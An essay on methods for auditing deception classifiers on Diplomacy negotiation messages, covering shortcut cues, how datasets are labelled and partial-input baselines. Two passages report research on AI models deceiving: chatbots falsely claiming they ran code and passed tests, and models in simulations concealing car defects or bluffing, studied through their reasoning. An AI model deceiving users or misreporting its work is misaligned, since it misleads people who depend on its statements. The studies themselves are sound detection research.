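Eisenstein points to a way to tell evidence from a shortcut. If the writer had the label in mind while writing, the text is an effect of the label, and we can compare what they wrote with what they would have written under a different label. Here, the question is whether the French player would have offered as much if they had meant to deliver. Liars can promise more because they don't intend to keep their promises. If that is why their offers are generous, lying causes the generosity, and the generosity is fair evidence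 of lying. But if the correlation exists only because one frequent liar in the training games is effusive with everybody, generosity is a shortcut, and a classifier that relies on it will fail with the next group of players.

The incentive to betray is also different, because it helps cause the lie. If the board changes so that betrayal offers more to gain, France's intentions can change even if its message stays the same.

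### The cue depends on who is lying

Some liars want to sound implausible. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, cites a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of which place the money in Nigeria and another 34% in other West African countries. Most people recognise the story at once, and Herley argues that this helps the scammer. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply leads to days of correspondence. The scammer wastes that effort on anyone who becomes suspicious before paying, and an absurd story keeps such people from replying.

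Suppose a scammer spends $20 worth of work on each reply that comes to nothing and gains $2,000 from each victim who pays. A plausible email might attract 10,000 replies, 50 of them from people who eventually pay. The scammer earns $100,000 from those 50, spends $199,000 on the other 9,950 and loses $99,000 overall. An outlandish email that attracts 500 replies, 30 of them from people who pay, makes a profit of $50,600. In Herley's general formula, pursuing everyone is worthwhile only if the share of people who will pay exceeds *C*/(*G* + *C*), where *C* is the cost of an attempt and *G* is the gain from a success.

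Herley's argument is elegant, but according to Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, its weakest point is that he has no data on which emails succeed. New scammers may be copying a format that worked for earlier ones, many of whom really were Nigerian.

A Diplomacy player, unlike a scammer, gains nothing by driving away sceptics. There are only six possible victims, the liar usually needs to fool a particular one, and the two may have to negotiate again next turn. A careful liar therefore makes the kind of offer an honest ally would make. If such liars made generous offers in only 5% of their lies, while honest players still made them in 10% of messages, the chance that a generous offer was a lie would drop to 2.6%, below the base rate. Generosity would then be mild evidence of honesty. A classifier that learned about generous offers from scam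 emails could do worse than chance against these players, so anyone who claims the cue is fair evidence has to specify whose lies it applies to.

### How people judge generous offers

People are also wary of generous offers. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 participants in the United States and Iran. In one, a research assistant offered cookies to strangers on a university campus. When he offered only a cookie, 39% ate one, but when he also offered $2 for eating it, only 21% did. Many of those who refused the paid offer thought something was wrong with the cookies. The researchers call these imagined drawbacks phantom costs.

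Wages showed a similar pattern. For a construction job that normally paid $15 an hour, people became more willing to accept as the offer rose to $35 and less willing above that. They were less willing to take the job at $960 an hour than at $15.

Vonasch and colleagues think people become suspicious of a generous offer when they expect the other party to be self-interested, the offer goes against that expectation, and nothing else explains it. Even an unflattering explanation can make people more willing to accept. On a scale from −10 to 10, participants' willingness to take a flight averaged 5.3 for a $205 flight, −1.1 for a $15 flight, and 1.4 for a $15 flight when they learned it had small, uncomfortable seats.

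Suspicion doesn't always lead to refusal. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) asked 855 people to imagine buying a used car at a discount of either 5% or 85%. The larger discount made them more suspicious and also more likely to buy.

These experiments measured how suspicious people were, not how often they were right, so they can't show that generosity predicts deceit. They do suggest that it is more sensible to ask whether the sender has a reason to be generous. France's offer looks less strange if Germany is about to attack France, because taking Belgium from Germany would then help both players. A classifier will miss this if it responds only to the size of the offer, but it will be easy to fool if it trusts any stated reason, since a liar can invent one.

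### Adding "too good to be true" to a prompt

Researchers can tell a large language model directly that a generous offer is a warning sign. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 messages from Reddit, Google Images and paid contributors, and asked nine models to label each one "scam", "clean" or "uncertain". One version of the prompt listed twelve common signs of a scam, including unsolicited contact, "Too Good to Be True Offers" and pressure to act quickly.

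Accuracy rose for seven models and fell slightly for the two that had done best without the list. The share of clean messages correctly labelled clean rose for six models and fell for three. The table shows five of the nine models.

| | Accuracy, basic prompt | Accuracy, with signs | Clean messages labelled clean, basic prompt | Clean messages labelled clean, with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 56% | 2% | 65% |
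| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 63% | 43% | 70% |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 57% | 63% | 11% | 57% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 62% | 61% | 33% | 28% |
| ChatGPT 4o1 | 64% | 63% | 58% | 55% |

Most of the models did better on clean messages with the list, which suggests that it didn't make them flag anything attractive. But the last two columns don't measure false alarms directly, because a clean message that a model doesn't label clean may be labeled "uncertain" instead of "scam". ChatGPT 4 Turbo improved on clean messages largely because it used the "uncertain" label less often, and its precision on scams fell from 67% to 63%.

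The effect of the generous-offer sign is unknown. Topcuoglu and colleagues added all twelve signs at once and also changed the rest of the instructions, so even the effect of the whole list is uncertain. Running the same prompt with and without the generous-offer sign would isolate its effect, preferably on messages that include many genuine bargains. The models tested are also well behind current ones, and the two strongest did slightly worse with the revised prompt, which suggests that better models may gain little from such a list.

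Testing a detector on honest messages that resemble scams is a more direct way to look for false alarms. The detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) wrongly flagged five of 76 such conversations (6.6%). The paper calls this rate a realistic upper bound for everyday use, although its own 95% confidence interval extends to 14.5%. The conversations included messages from real recruiters and ordinary haggling, but had no separate category for genuine offers that were unusually generous, the case that matters most here.

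### Four statements to test

A classifier that uses generosity only as evidence should satisfy the first two statements below, and one that detects deception in a fuller sense should satisfy all four.

1. **Wording cues:** If the proposed orders stay the same, rewriting a message in flatter or more effusive language changes the score no more than that wording predicts lying among players who are new to the classifier.
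2. **Offer value:** If the wording, the incentive to betray and the sender's record stay the same, a more valuable offer raises the score only as much as lies are more common among such offers.
3. **Incentive to betray:** If the message and the offer value stay the same, the score rises when the sender has more to gain from breaking the promise than from keeping it. A text-only classifier fails this automatically.
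4. **Evidence of intention:** If the message, the offer value and the incentive all stay the same, the score rises when the sender has told another player something that contradicts the offer, or has recently broken a similar promise. CTRL-D can't satisfy this statement, since it receives one message at a time.

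## Checking whether the labels and data allow intention to be learned

A classifier can learn to use evidence of intention only if its input contains such evidence and its training labels depend on what senders intended. An auditor can check both conditions before training anything, mostly by reading the creators' account of how they made the dataset.

### Where deception labels come from

A lie can look exactly like an honest message, so researchers who build a deception dataset need a source for the labels other than the text itself. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) gathers 14 English datasets, 164,085 texts in all, whose creators took their labels from very different sources. Those datasets and more recent work use five main labeling methods.

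| Source of the label | Example | What a classifier may learn instead of intention |
|---|---|---|
| The sender declares it | Diplomacy players mark their own lies | What players are willing to call a lie |
| A role decides it | Mafia players get honest or deceptive roles at random | How people write in that role, even when they tell the truth |
| Someone compares the message with an action | A reviewer checks a promise against the player's orders | Which promises are hard to keep |
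| A third party judges it | Researchers label court testimony from the evidence and the verdict | Whatever the judge finds suspicious |
| Paid writers lie on request | Workers invent hotel reviews for a fee | How paid writers differ from everyone else |

The hotel reviews come from OpSpam, a dataset of 800 truthful reviews copied from sites such as TripAdvisor and 800 fake ones written by paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A classifier can separate the two groups by picking up how people write on each site, or whether the writer knows anything about the hotel. Neither cue would help much in detecting a real guest who lies about a stay. The Boulder Lies and Truth Corpus avoids part of this problem because paid workers wrote both its truthful and its fake reviews.

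Labels from third parties can be circular. The labels in DeRev2014, a set of Amazon book reviews, were based on a list of warning signs that a review is fake. A classifier with access to those signs would just relearn the list. The labels in a later version, DeRev2018, were based on knowledge of which book authors had solicited fake reviews.

Several of these methods could build the generous-offer shortcut into the data. A paid writer who has to invent a deceptive offer may make it implausibly generous because people expect scams to look that way. A judge who distrusts generous offers will label more of them deceptive. When labels are based on actions, players who promise a lot may be labeled deceptive more often simply because their promises are harder to keep. In all three cases, generosity would help predict the label, but the label would be a poor guide to intention.

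### The ceiling on text-only classifiers

Suppose that, over many games, 200 players send exactly the same offer of support into Belgium, and 40 of them are lying. A text-only classifier has to give all 200 messages the same score, so it is right 80% of the time if it labels them honest and 20% if it labels them deceptive. A bigger model can't beat 80% on these messages, because their text is identical.

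For any given text, accuracy therefore can't exceed P(deceptive | text) or 1 − P(deceptive | text), whichever is larger. Averaging over all texts, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the ceiling for every text-only classifier:

highest possible accuracy = E[max(P(deceptive | text), 1 − P(deceptive | text))]

A classifier can exceed this ceiling only if it receives more information. Suppose 50 of the 200 senders have recently broken a promise, and 30 of those 50 are lying. Among the other 150, only 10 are lying. A classifier that also receives each sender's record can flag those 50 senders and no others. It then correctly classifies 30 lies and 140 honest offers, or 85% of the total. Its scores are also more useful, because it can assign 0.60 to senders who recently broke a promise and about 0.07 to the others, instead of 0.20 to everyone.

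No model can detect a plan that leaves no trace in its input. Saying that a classifier understands intention therefore makes sense only if it means that the classifier's score responds to evidence of intention in the input.

The ceiling on accuracy is hard to measure because most texts longer than a few words occur only once in a dataset, so nobody can count how often each one is a lie. If a classifier reaches some accuracy on new texts, the ceiling is at least about that high. Low accuracy is much weaker evidence that the ceiling is low, because a better model might find something that the first one missed.

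The ceiling is also uninformative when lies are rare. If no message in a set has more than a 50% chance of being a lie, the most accurate classifier flags nothing. Extra evidence that raises a message's chance of being a lie from 5% to 40% would not change the ceiling, even though it would be useful to a player.

### DeFaBel: arguing against one's own beliefs

Velutharambath and colleagues designed their DeFaBel essay datasets so that labels would depend only on belief. A text counts as deceptive if its writer argues for a statement that they don't believe. The topics came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers surveyed people on 50 of these questions and kept the 30 on which beliefs varied most, such as whether camels store water or fat in their humps.

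For the first German dataset, 171 people argued for statements that the researchers had assigned to them, then reported whether they believed those statements. This produced 643 deceptive texts and 388 truthful ones. The researchers later recognized that arguing for a claim may lead someone to believe it, so a text that was deceptive when written could be labelled truthful.

A second German dataset and an English one used a different procedure. Each participant saw ten statements in five opposing pairs, chose the one they believed most strongly, confirmed the choice and gave reasons for it. They then wrote two texts in random order, one for that statement and one for its opposite. The instructions promised a bonus for convincing arguments and warned that the texts would appear in a public forum. Everyone got the bonus. The procedure produced 968 German and 804 English texts, half of them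 deceptive.

In the new design, each participant wrote one text of each kind on the same topic, so neither the topic nor the writer's general style can predict the label. But if most participants chose the correct statement from a pair, their deceptive texts would mostly argue for falsehoods, and a model could beat chance by checking facts rather than detecting intention.

### Cues and scores on DeFaBel

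Psychologists have proposed many signs of lying in text, such as fewer words, less use of "I" and more negative emotion. Velutharambath and colleagues measured several dozen of them and calculated each one's correlation with the label, from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means the feature was more common in truthful texts.

In the three DeFaBel datasets, the strongest correlations between text features and the labels were about 0.09 in either direction, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the labels. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In DecOp, an older dataset in which people argued for and against their own opinions on subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, the correlation was 0.30 for the use of "I" and 0.25 for text length. The correlation for length in the English DeFaBel texts was −0.09.

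The researchers then trained several kinds of classifier and tested them on topics that did not appear in the training data. The table gives accuracy for three of these classifiers. Roughly half the texts in every test set are deceptive, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Dataset | What people wrote | Test texts | Logistic regression on wording features | Fine-tuned BERT-style classifier | Mistral 7B with a simple prompt |
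|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecOp | Opinions on disputed issues | 500 | 74% | 78% | 62% |
| Open Domain | Single sentences on any subject | 1,434 | 58% | 72% | 71% |
| Intention | Plans for the coming week | 328 | 62% | 70% | 57% |
| Cross-Cultural | Opinions and descriptions of a friend | 400 | 59% | 62% | 49% |
| DeFaBel, English | Arguments about factual claims | 150 | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| DeFaBel, second German | Arguments about factual claims | 192 | 53% | 55% | 46% |

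The DeFaBel test sets are small. The English score of 53%, on 150 texts, has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 61%, and the interval for the German score is about 48% to 62%. These results alone would be compatible with a modest ability to spot deception. However, the fine-tuned classifiers scored 48% in English and 46% in German in cross-validation on the larger training portions, which makes such an ability less likely.

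Some of that failure could come from the training. In cross-validation, the fine-tuned classifiers' F1 scores were low enough to suggest that they often gave nearly every text the same label. Lack of data is probably not the whole reason. The English DeFaBel set had 654 texts for training and cross-validation, not many fewer than the 800 in the Cross-Cultural set, where the same kind of classifier reached 70%.

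The prompted language models failed in a different way, calling almost everything truthful when given a simple prompt. Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5% of the deceptive texts in the English test set. Mistral, the model whose errors the researchers examined most closely, often treated accuracy as honesty. One participant who believed that camels store water in their humps wrote a correct explanation of why they don't. Mistral judged the text honest because its author was "stating accurate information", even though the prompt stated that intention mattered more than factual accuracy.

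Better prompts did not help much. Asking the smaller models to reason step by step made them flag more texts, including honest ones. Larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, were not substantially better. When four labelled examples similar to the text were added to a more detailed prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 66% to 76% on DecOp, but only from 47% to 49% on the English DeFaBel texts. DecOp evidently has patterns that a model can pick up from a few examples. All of these models are well behind current ones, so a newer model might still find usable patterns in DeFaBel.

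### What the DeFaBel result means for offers

Velutharambath and colleagues suspected quirks in the older datasets, and DecOp could have one. If most of its writers supported gay marriage, most of the essays against it would be deceptive, and a classifier could do well by recognising which side an essay takes. Testing on new topics makes this shortcut less reliable but doesn't rule it out, because people's views on such issues tend to be correlated.

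The researchers themselves raise another explanation. They told DeFaBel participants to be convincing, and a persuasive essay may sound much the same whether or not its author believes it. The cues in DecOp could therefore be real effects of lying about one's opinions, and the instruction to persuade could have hidden them in DeFaBel. Comparing the two datasets can't show which explanation is right, because they differ in their topics as well as their instructions.

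DeFaBel has more serious limits as evidence about negotiation. The participants lied because a researcher told them to, about topics that mattered little to them, and were paid the same however well they lied. They also misreported a belief about the world, whereas a Diplomacy player who falsely promises support misreports a plan. A plan has to fit the player's other messages and later orders, so lying about it has more chances to leave evidence. DeFaBel gives good reason to doubt that deception has a general style, but it contains none of the evidence a Diplomacy classifier should use.

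### Training on one dataset and testing on another

If deception had a general style, a classifier that learned it from hotel reviews should also work on court testimony. Velutharambath and Klinger tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on each of their 14 datasets and testing every model on all 14. Measured by F1 on deceptive texts, most models did better on the dataset they were trained on than on the others, and models transferred better between similar datasets.

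Even the better transfer scores may not beat flagging every review as fake. A model trained on the Boulder reviews scored 0.66 on OpSpam, where flagging every review would score 0.67 because half of them are fake. A model trained on OpSpam scored 0.76 on the Boulder reviews. That score can't be judged from the paper, because its table lists 451 of the 1,492 Boulder reviews as deceptive, while its text gives 451 as the number of truthful ones. Flagging every review would score 0.46 if the table is right and 0.82 if the text is.

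On Diplomacy, RoBERTa had an F1 of 0 and an accuracy of 95%, the same scores as a program that flags nothing. Velutharambath and Klinger attribute this to the rarity of lies in the data and suggest showing the model the deceptive examples more often during training. That seems right, because CTRL-D, which also uses a BERT-style classifier and learned from the same twelve games, caught 19 of 80 lies. The F1 of 0 is therefore better evidence about how RoBERTa was set up than about whether Diplomacy lies can be detected.

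Box of Lies, a talk-show game, has the opposite distortion because 80% of its labelled statements are deceptive. Models scored very well on it, but flagging every statement as deceptive would give an F1 of 0.89.

Velutharambath and Klinger also looked at individual cues and found that many of them correlate with truthfulness in one dataset and with deception in another. In DecOp, a set of opinion essays, truthful texts are longer than deceptive ones (correlation 0.25). Lies are slightly longer in Diplomacy (−0.10), and they are also longer in a radio game where panellists tell one true story and two false ones (−0.21). A classifier that learned from DecOp to treat short texts as deceptive would do worse on the other two datasets than if it had ignored length.

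The two sets of Amazon book reviews are more revealing because they share a subject and a website. Use of "I" correlates with truthfulness at 0.39 in one set and −0.16 in the other. This gap is more likely to come from differences in how the creators collected the reviews and decided which were fake than from a change in how people lie about books.

### How to read a failed transfer

A classifier may fail on a new dataset because it learned a shortcut from the old one, or because deception itself differs between the two domains. Someone faking a hotel review has to invent details of a stay, while someone planning a betrayal in Diplomacy has to conceal a move. A classifier that had learned to recognise invented details would be using legitimate evidence of deception in hotel reviews, but would still fail in Diplomacy.

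Practical differences between the datasets, such as unequal base rates, also make intention harder to learn. Average text length ranges from about 9 tokens in one dataset to nearly 4,700 in another, and "deceptive" texts include false testimony, radio jokes and reviews of products the reviewer doesn't know.

Successful transfer can also be misleading. If paid writers produced the fake texts in both datasets, the classifier may only be recognizing how paid writers write. Tests across datasets are most informative when only one thing changes. For generous offers, researchers could train a classifier on some Diplomacy players and test it on others in similar games. The rules and the purpose of lying would stay the same, so a large drop in performance would suggest that the classifier had learned the habits of particular players. Researchers could also keep the same messages and compare labels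 from two sources, such as the sender's own declaration and a check of the orders.

### Leaving intention out of the definition

Another option is to define deception without reference to intention. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) does this in a chatbot-auditing method developed at Microsoft. One AI model plays a user and talks to the chatbot for up to six turns, and another judges the transcript. The researchers considered limiting deception to deliberate falsehoods but rejected the idea because a transcript alone doesn't reveal intent.

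The judge instead looks for misrepresentation that could affect what the user believes or does. A statement fails if it conflicts with the documents, tool outputs and other facts supplied for the test, or if it claims more certainty than they support. For example, a chatbot fails if it says it ran code and the tests passed when the transcript shows it ran nothing.

This is a sensible choice for auditing a product, since a false report harms a user who relies on it equally, whatever caused it. It doesn't suit a classifier meant to detect lies, because the labels group honest errors with deliberate falsehoods. It also works poorly for offers, because when France promises support, there is no record yet of what France will order, so the promise may not conflict with anything the judge can check.

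The labels still depend on the judge if intention is dropped. GPT-5.5 passed 82% of 120 transcripts and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80% of the same set, but both failed only 10 of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them failed. If each had failed the same number at random, they would have had four or five in common. Opus more often failed transcripts for mild concessions under pressure from the user, and GPT-5.5 for literal factual errors. A third judge, Grok 4.3, passed 95%. A classifier trained on any of these sets of labels would learn that judge's standard for deception, so Fogliato and colleagues recommend naming the judge and testing alternatives.

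### Taking labels from recorded actions

Merrill and Srivastava (2026) avoid judges in *The Point of No Return* by building simulations in which a program holds all the relevant facts. They put AI models in five settings where deception gives them an advantage, without telling them to deceive. In Car Sales, the seller has a private list of the car's defects and the buyer asks questions. The label is "deceptive" if the seller conceals or downplays a defect on the list. In Bluff, a card game, the label is "deceptive" if the cards a player puts face down don't match the rank the player announces.

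The way they selected examples also stops a classifier from predicting the label from how much the seller had to hide. They ran each starting situation repeatedly and kept one honest and one deceptive response, so both responses in a pair are about the same car with the same defects. In a Diplomacy dataset built this way, the player would have the same incentive to betray in both examples of a pair.

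Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that their labels record actions, not intent. The problem is clearest in Maze Guide, where a guide with a full map directs an explorer and earns money for every instruction. Any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, so a guide who misreads the map gets the same label as one who deliberately lengthens the route to earn more. Comparing promises with orders in Diplomacy has a similar flaw.

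Unlike Diplomacy messages, these simulations include the reasoning that the AI models write before they act. The researchers looked for the sentence in that reasoning at which a deceptive outcome suddenly became much more likely. They then showed human readers 100 pieces of reasoning that had all ended in deception. The majority of readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when the text stopped just before the key sentence, and in 79% when it included the sentence. This shows how much more often readers predict deception when the input contains a statement of the plan, but the study can't show how often they would raise a false alarm, because none of the examples ended honestly.

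The wording of the reasoning predicted these turning points poorly. Merrill and Srivastava trained predictors on four settings and tested them on the fifth. Predictors based on words scored between 0.47 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those based on the model's attention, meaning which earlier parts of the text it was using, scored between 0.64 and 0.73. Nobody can take such attention measurements from a human player, but the result for words again suggests that signs of deception in wording are specific to the setting.

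### A checklist for auditing a dataset

These questions are worth answering before anyone trains a deception classifier or trusts its score.

1. Who or what set each label, and could they have known what the sender planned? It is also worth counting the labels again. Velutharambath and Klinger list 887 lies in the Diplomacy data, while Wongkamjan and colleagues count 842 among the same number of messages.
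2. Did the same people write the honest and the deceptive texts, with the same instructions and the same pay?
3. If judges set the labels, how often do two of them agree on the messages that at least one of them flags?
4. Do any texts occur more than once with different labels? Short Diplomacy messages such as "Deal." probably do, and they give a direct, if limited, estimate of the ceiling.
5. Which evidence of intention does the input include? Earlier promises, messages to other players and orders from previous turns would all qualify. If the input has none of these and the messages themselves give nothing away, a good score can't show that the classifier responds to intention.
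6. How common are generous offers among the lies, and how common are they among the honest messages? The auditor should define "generous" before looking at the labels, and should check how many different players made the offers. If nearly all the generous offers in the training data are lies, a classifier can fit the labels by flagging generosity and has little reason to learn anything else about them. The 28 proposals in CTRL-D's hand-annotated messages are far too few to show how an honest generous offer differs from a deceptive one.

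## Comparing the classifier with models that see only part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model that researchers train on only part of the input to see how well that part predicts the label. If a model that receives only the offer value detects lies almost as well as the full classifier, the full classifier's score is no evidence that it uses anything beyond the offer value. The test requires some extra training runs but no new messages or labels.

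*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps. The researcher chooses a part of the input, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set. If the researcher instead deleted part of the input to a finished classifier, the classifier might fail only because it had never received such input before.

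The idea became well known through natural language inference, where researchers call the first sentence of each pair the premise and the second, which may or may not follow from it, the hypothesis. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone from ten datasets. On six of the ten, the network did better than always giving the most common label, which should not have been possible without the premise. On SNLI, the best known of the datasets, it was right 69% of the time, against 34% for the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues' word-counting classifier did about as well in the same year. On a dataset about semantic roles, Poliak and colleagues' network scored 86.6%, while the best published model that saw both sentences had scored 80.6%. Researchers still use the test. *Product-of-Experts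 Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) includes a hypothesis-only model built on ELECTRA, a successor to BERT.

### Limited models for an offer-based detector

The table lists nine inputs worth comparing for a detector like CTRL-D, which combines a message with the game values Bait, Switch and Edge. It gives invented F1 scores on lies for two detectors that look equally good when they receive the full input.

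| Input | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Offer value (Bait) alone | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Message length alone | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Bag of words | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| One message, without earlier messages | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| One message, with the offer masked | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| All three game values, no text | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| All the text, no game values | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| All the text and the game values | 0.37 | 0.38 |
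| All the text, with game values from another message | 0.19 | 0.20 |

A bag of words records which words a message contains but not their order. Masking replaces the units, provinces and moves with placeholders, so the French offer of support into Belgium becomes "ORDER. PROMISE, and I want nothing for it." The rows for one message and for all the text differ only if the detector also receives earlier messages, and CTRL-D does not receive them.

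A model that sees only the offer value scores an F1 of 0.34, compared with 0.37 for the full detector A. The text-only model also does well, but not once the offer is masked, so the useful part of the text is probably the offer itself. Detector A's F1 is therefore not evidence that it detects anything beyond generous offers. For detector B, no model that sees only one part of the input does well, so the label seems to depend on how the message relates to the game values. For example, a promise might sound like a small favour on a board where accepting it would leave the recipient exposed.

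If the masked message scored nearly as high as the full input, the classifier would probably be using the wording around the offer as a shortcut. If the text alone scored as high as the text with game values, the game values would be adding nothing. CTRL-D lacks the ablation needed to rule this out.

In the last row, unlike the others, the researcher keeps the finished detector and gives each test message the game values of another message. If the score barely changes, the detector makes little use of the values. Here both detectors lose about half their F1, so both use them. The researcher should swap values only between messages that contain proposals. Otherwise some ordinary chat would have values attached, and the detector might react to that mismatch. Retraining the detector on shuffled values is also a useful check. The retrained detector should do no better than the text-only model.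 If it does, the presence of the values probably reveals something about the label.

### A shortcut that the full model doesn't take

If a cue-only model performs well, the data contain a shortcut, but the full model may not rely on it, since it also sees the rest of the input and could use that instead.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model uses the premise even when the hypothesis alone often gives away the answer. On SNLI, a RoBERTa model got 70% right from the hypothesis alone and 91% from both sentences. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model had answered correctly and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. For example, one hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. Moving her from a green field to the Sahara in the premise changed the label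 from "contradiction" to "entailment". A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would have kept its old answer. The full model gave the new, correct answer in about 73% of 300 such cases, but in only 42% of those where the label changed from "neutral" to "entailment". It used the premise despite the shortcut, but not reliably.

Whether a model relies on the shortcut depends heavily on the dataset. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced one part of each example with the same part of a random other example, the method behind the shuffled row above. The two parts were then unrelated, so a model using both should have changed its answer. On MNLI, an inference dataset that covers more genres than SNLI, twelve fine-tuned models changed their answers between 47% and 82% of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading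 comprehension dataset, the figure was at least 97%, even though models that see only part of the input had done very well on that dataset too.

Random swaps are harder to interpret for offers than for sentence pairs. Two unrelated sentences have an obvious correct label, "neutral", but a Diplomacy message with the wrong game values doesn't, so the researcher can only check whether the detector gets worse overall. Some swapped values will also fit the message by chance. Elazar and colleagues had to exclude SNLI for a similar reason, as "neutral" was the correct label for only 70% of the random pairs they inspected.

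How much a model relies on a superficial cue seems to depend heavily on its training. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a model reads the log of an AI agent's work and identifies the step where it went wrong. In one benchmark with artificially inserted errors, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the error in 310 of 311 logs, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, with no training on the benchmark, scored 59%, while small models fine-tuned on its labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, and the models without such training lost at most 9. The cue was available to all the models, but only the fine-tuned ones relied on it heavily. BERT-style deception classifiers are also fine-tuned on labels,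 so if a model given only the cue scores well, that should count as a serious warning that the classifiers may rely on the cue too.

Two models can also reach the same score by getting different examples right. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a word-counting classifier each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 of these were the same. Xu and Gao break the difference in accuracy down as follows:

accuracy of full model − accuracy of limited model = *G* − *L*

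*G* is the share of examples that only the full model gets right, and *L* is the share that only the limited model gets right. Here both were 46 out of 163, or 28%, so the difference was zero. In deception detection, if the full model catches many of the lies that the offer-value model misses, without many extra false alarms, it must be using something besides the offer's generosity.

A dataset can contain shortcuts even if models that see only part of the input do poorly on it. Feng and colleagues made a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Only the two code words together revealed the label, so a model given one sentence could do no better than chance, while a model given both could get every label right without understanding either sentence. Something similar happens in the real data, where adding only the premise's last noun to the hypothesis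 raised a BERT model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. Detector B's results could have the same kind of cause, for instance if one player in the training games wrote "my friend" in all kinds of messages but lied only when Switch was high.

### Word lists, context and power in Diplomacy

The Diplomacy dataset behind CTRL-D came with several models, from ones that use word lists to ones that use whole conversations. Together, they are the closest thing to a partial-input comparison on real negotiations.

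Peskov and colleagues had players negotiate through a bot on the chat service Discord. The bot held back each of the 17,289 messages until the sender marked it as truthful or a lie, and the recipient then marked whether they believed it. Players earned at least $40 for finishing a game, plus $24 for winning and $10 for the most successful lies. The bonus for lying was small so that nobody would be tempted to mark every message as a lie.

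A message that mixed truth and lies counted as a lie. Longer messages have more room for a lie, so this rule alone could make length predict the label. Velutharambath and Klinger found that lies in this dataset are slightly longer, which is a good reason to include the length-only model.

Peskov and colleagues trained their models on nine games, tuned them on one and tested them on two. The simplest model used eight word lists from *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, a 2015 study by Niculae and colleagues of friendships that end in betrayal in an online strategy game. The lists cover features such as claims, comparisons and references to the future. The LSTM is an older kind of neural network that processes words in order, and the context LSTM also receives the earlier messages in the conversation. "Power" is the sender's number of supply centres minus the recipient's. Both scores in the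 table run from 0 to 100, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for honest messages.

| | Lie F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 14.9 | 39.8 |
| Word lists | 24.6 | 52.8 |
| Word lists and power | 23.7 | 52.9 |
| Bag of words | 19.1 | 54.3 |
| Bag of words and power | 20.2 | 54.9 |
| LSTM, one message | 13.7 | 53.8 |
| Context LSTM | 19.2 | 55.8 |
| Context LSTM and BERT | 13.5 | 52.7 |
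| Context LSTM and power | 27.0 | 57.2 |
| Context LSTM, power and BERT | 20.9 | 56.1 |
| Human recipients | 22.5 | 58.1 |

The best model has a lie F1 of 27.0, but the word lists reach 24.6 without word order, context or any information about the game. Random guessing scores 14.9, so the word lists recover (24.6 − 14.9) / (27.0 − 14.9), or 80%, of the best model's advantage over guessing. The dataset clearly contains wording cues to lying. The remaining 2.4-point gap could be chance, since the test games contain only a couple of hundred lies.

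Adding earlier messages raised the LSTM's score from 13.7 to 19.2, and adding power raised it to 27.0. Power hardly changed the scores of the word-list and bag-of-words models, so it may help only in combination with the conversation. However, no model used power alone, and the difference in supply centres might predict a good share of the lies without any text. Adding BERT made both context models worse, and Peskov and colleagues think the training set was probably too small for it.

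The two scores together also let us estimate how often each model flagged a message as a lie. For the best model, the F1 on honest messages is about 2 × 57.2 − 27.0 = 87.4. To get both figures, it would have to flag about a fifth of all messages, catch nearly half the lies and be right about one time in five when it flags a message. Human recipients flagged about 7% of messages, caught 20% of the lies and were right a quarter of the time. The model therefore has a higher F1 because it flags many more messages than people do, not because its flags are more accurate.

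The paper states that humans spot 88.3% of lies, but by its own count they caught 42 of 207. The 88.3% matches their accuracy over all messages, and a program that flagged nothing would have been about 92% accurate.

### The words that lean towards lies

In the bag-of-words model, words used to profess sincerity, such as "sincerely" and "frankly", count towards the label "lie". So do words that Peskov and colleagues associate with apology, such as "accusation" and "fallout", and the names of contested territories, such as Budapest and Sevastopol. "Dude", "fyi", "weekend" and the name of a safer territory, Berlin, count towards the label "truth".

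Territory names show how hard it can be to separate evidence from a shortcut. Players have more to gain by lying about a province they are fighting over, so its name carries some information about the incentive to betray. But a bag-of-words model gives "Budapest" the same weight even when Austria has held the city securely for years. With only nine training games, a few betrayals in the Balkans could also account for much of that weight.

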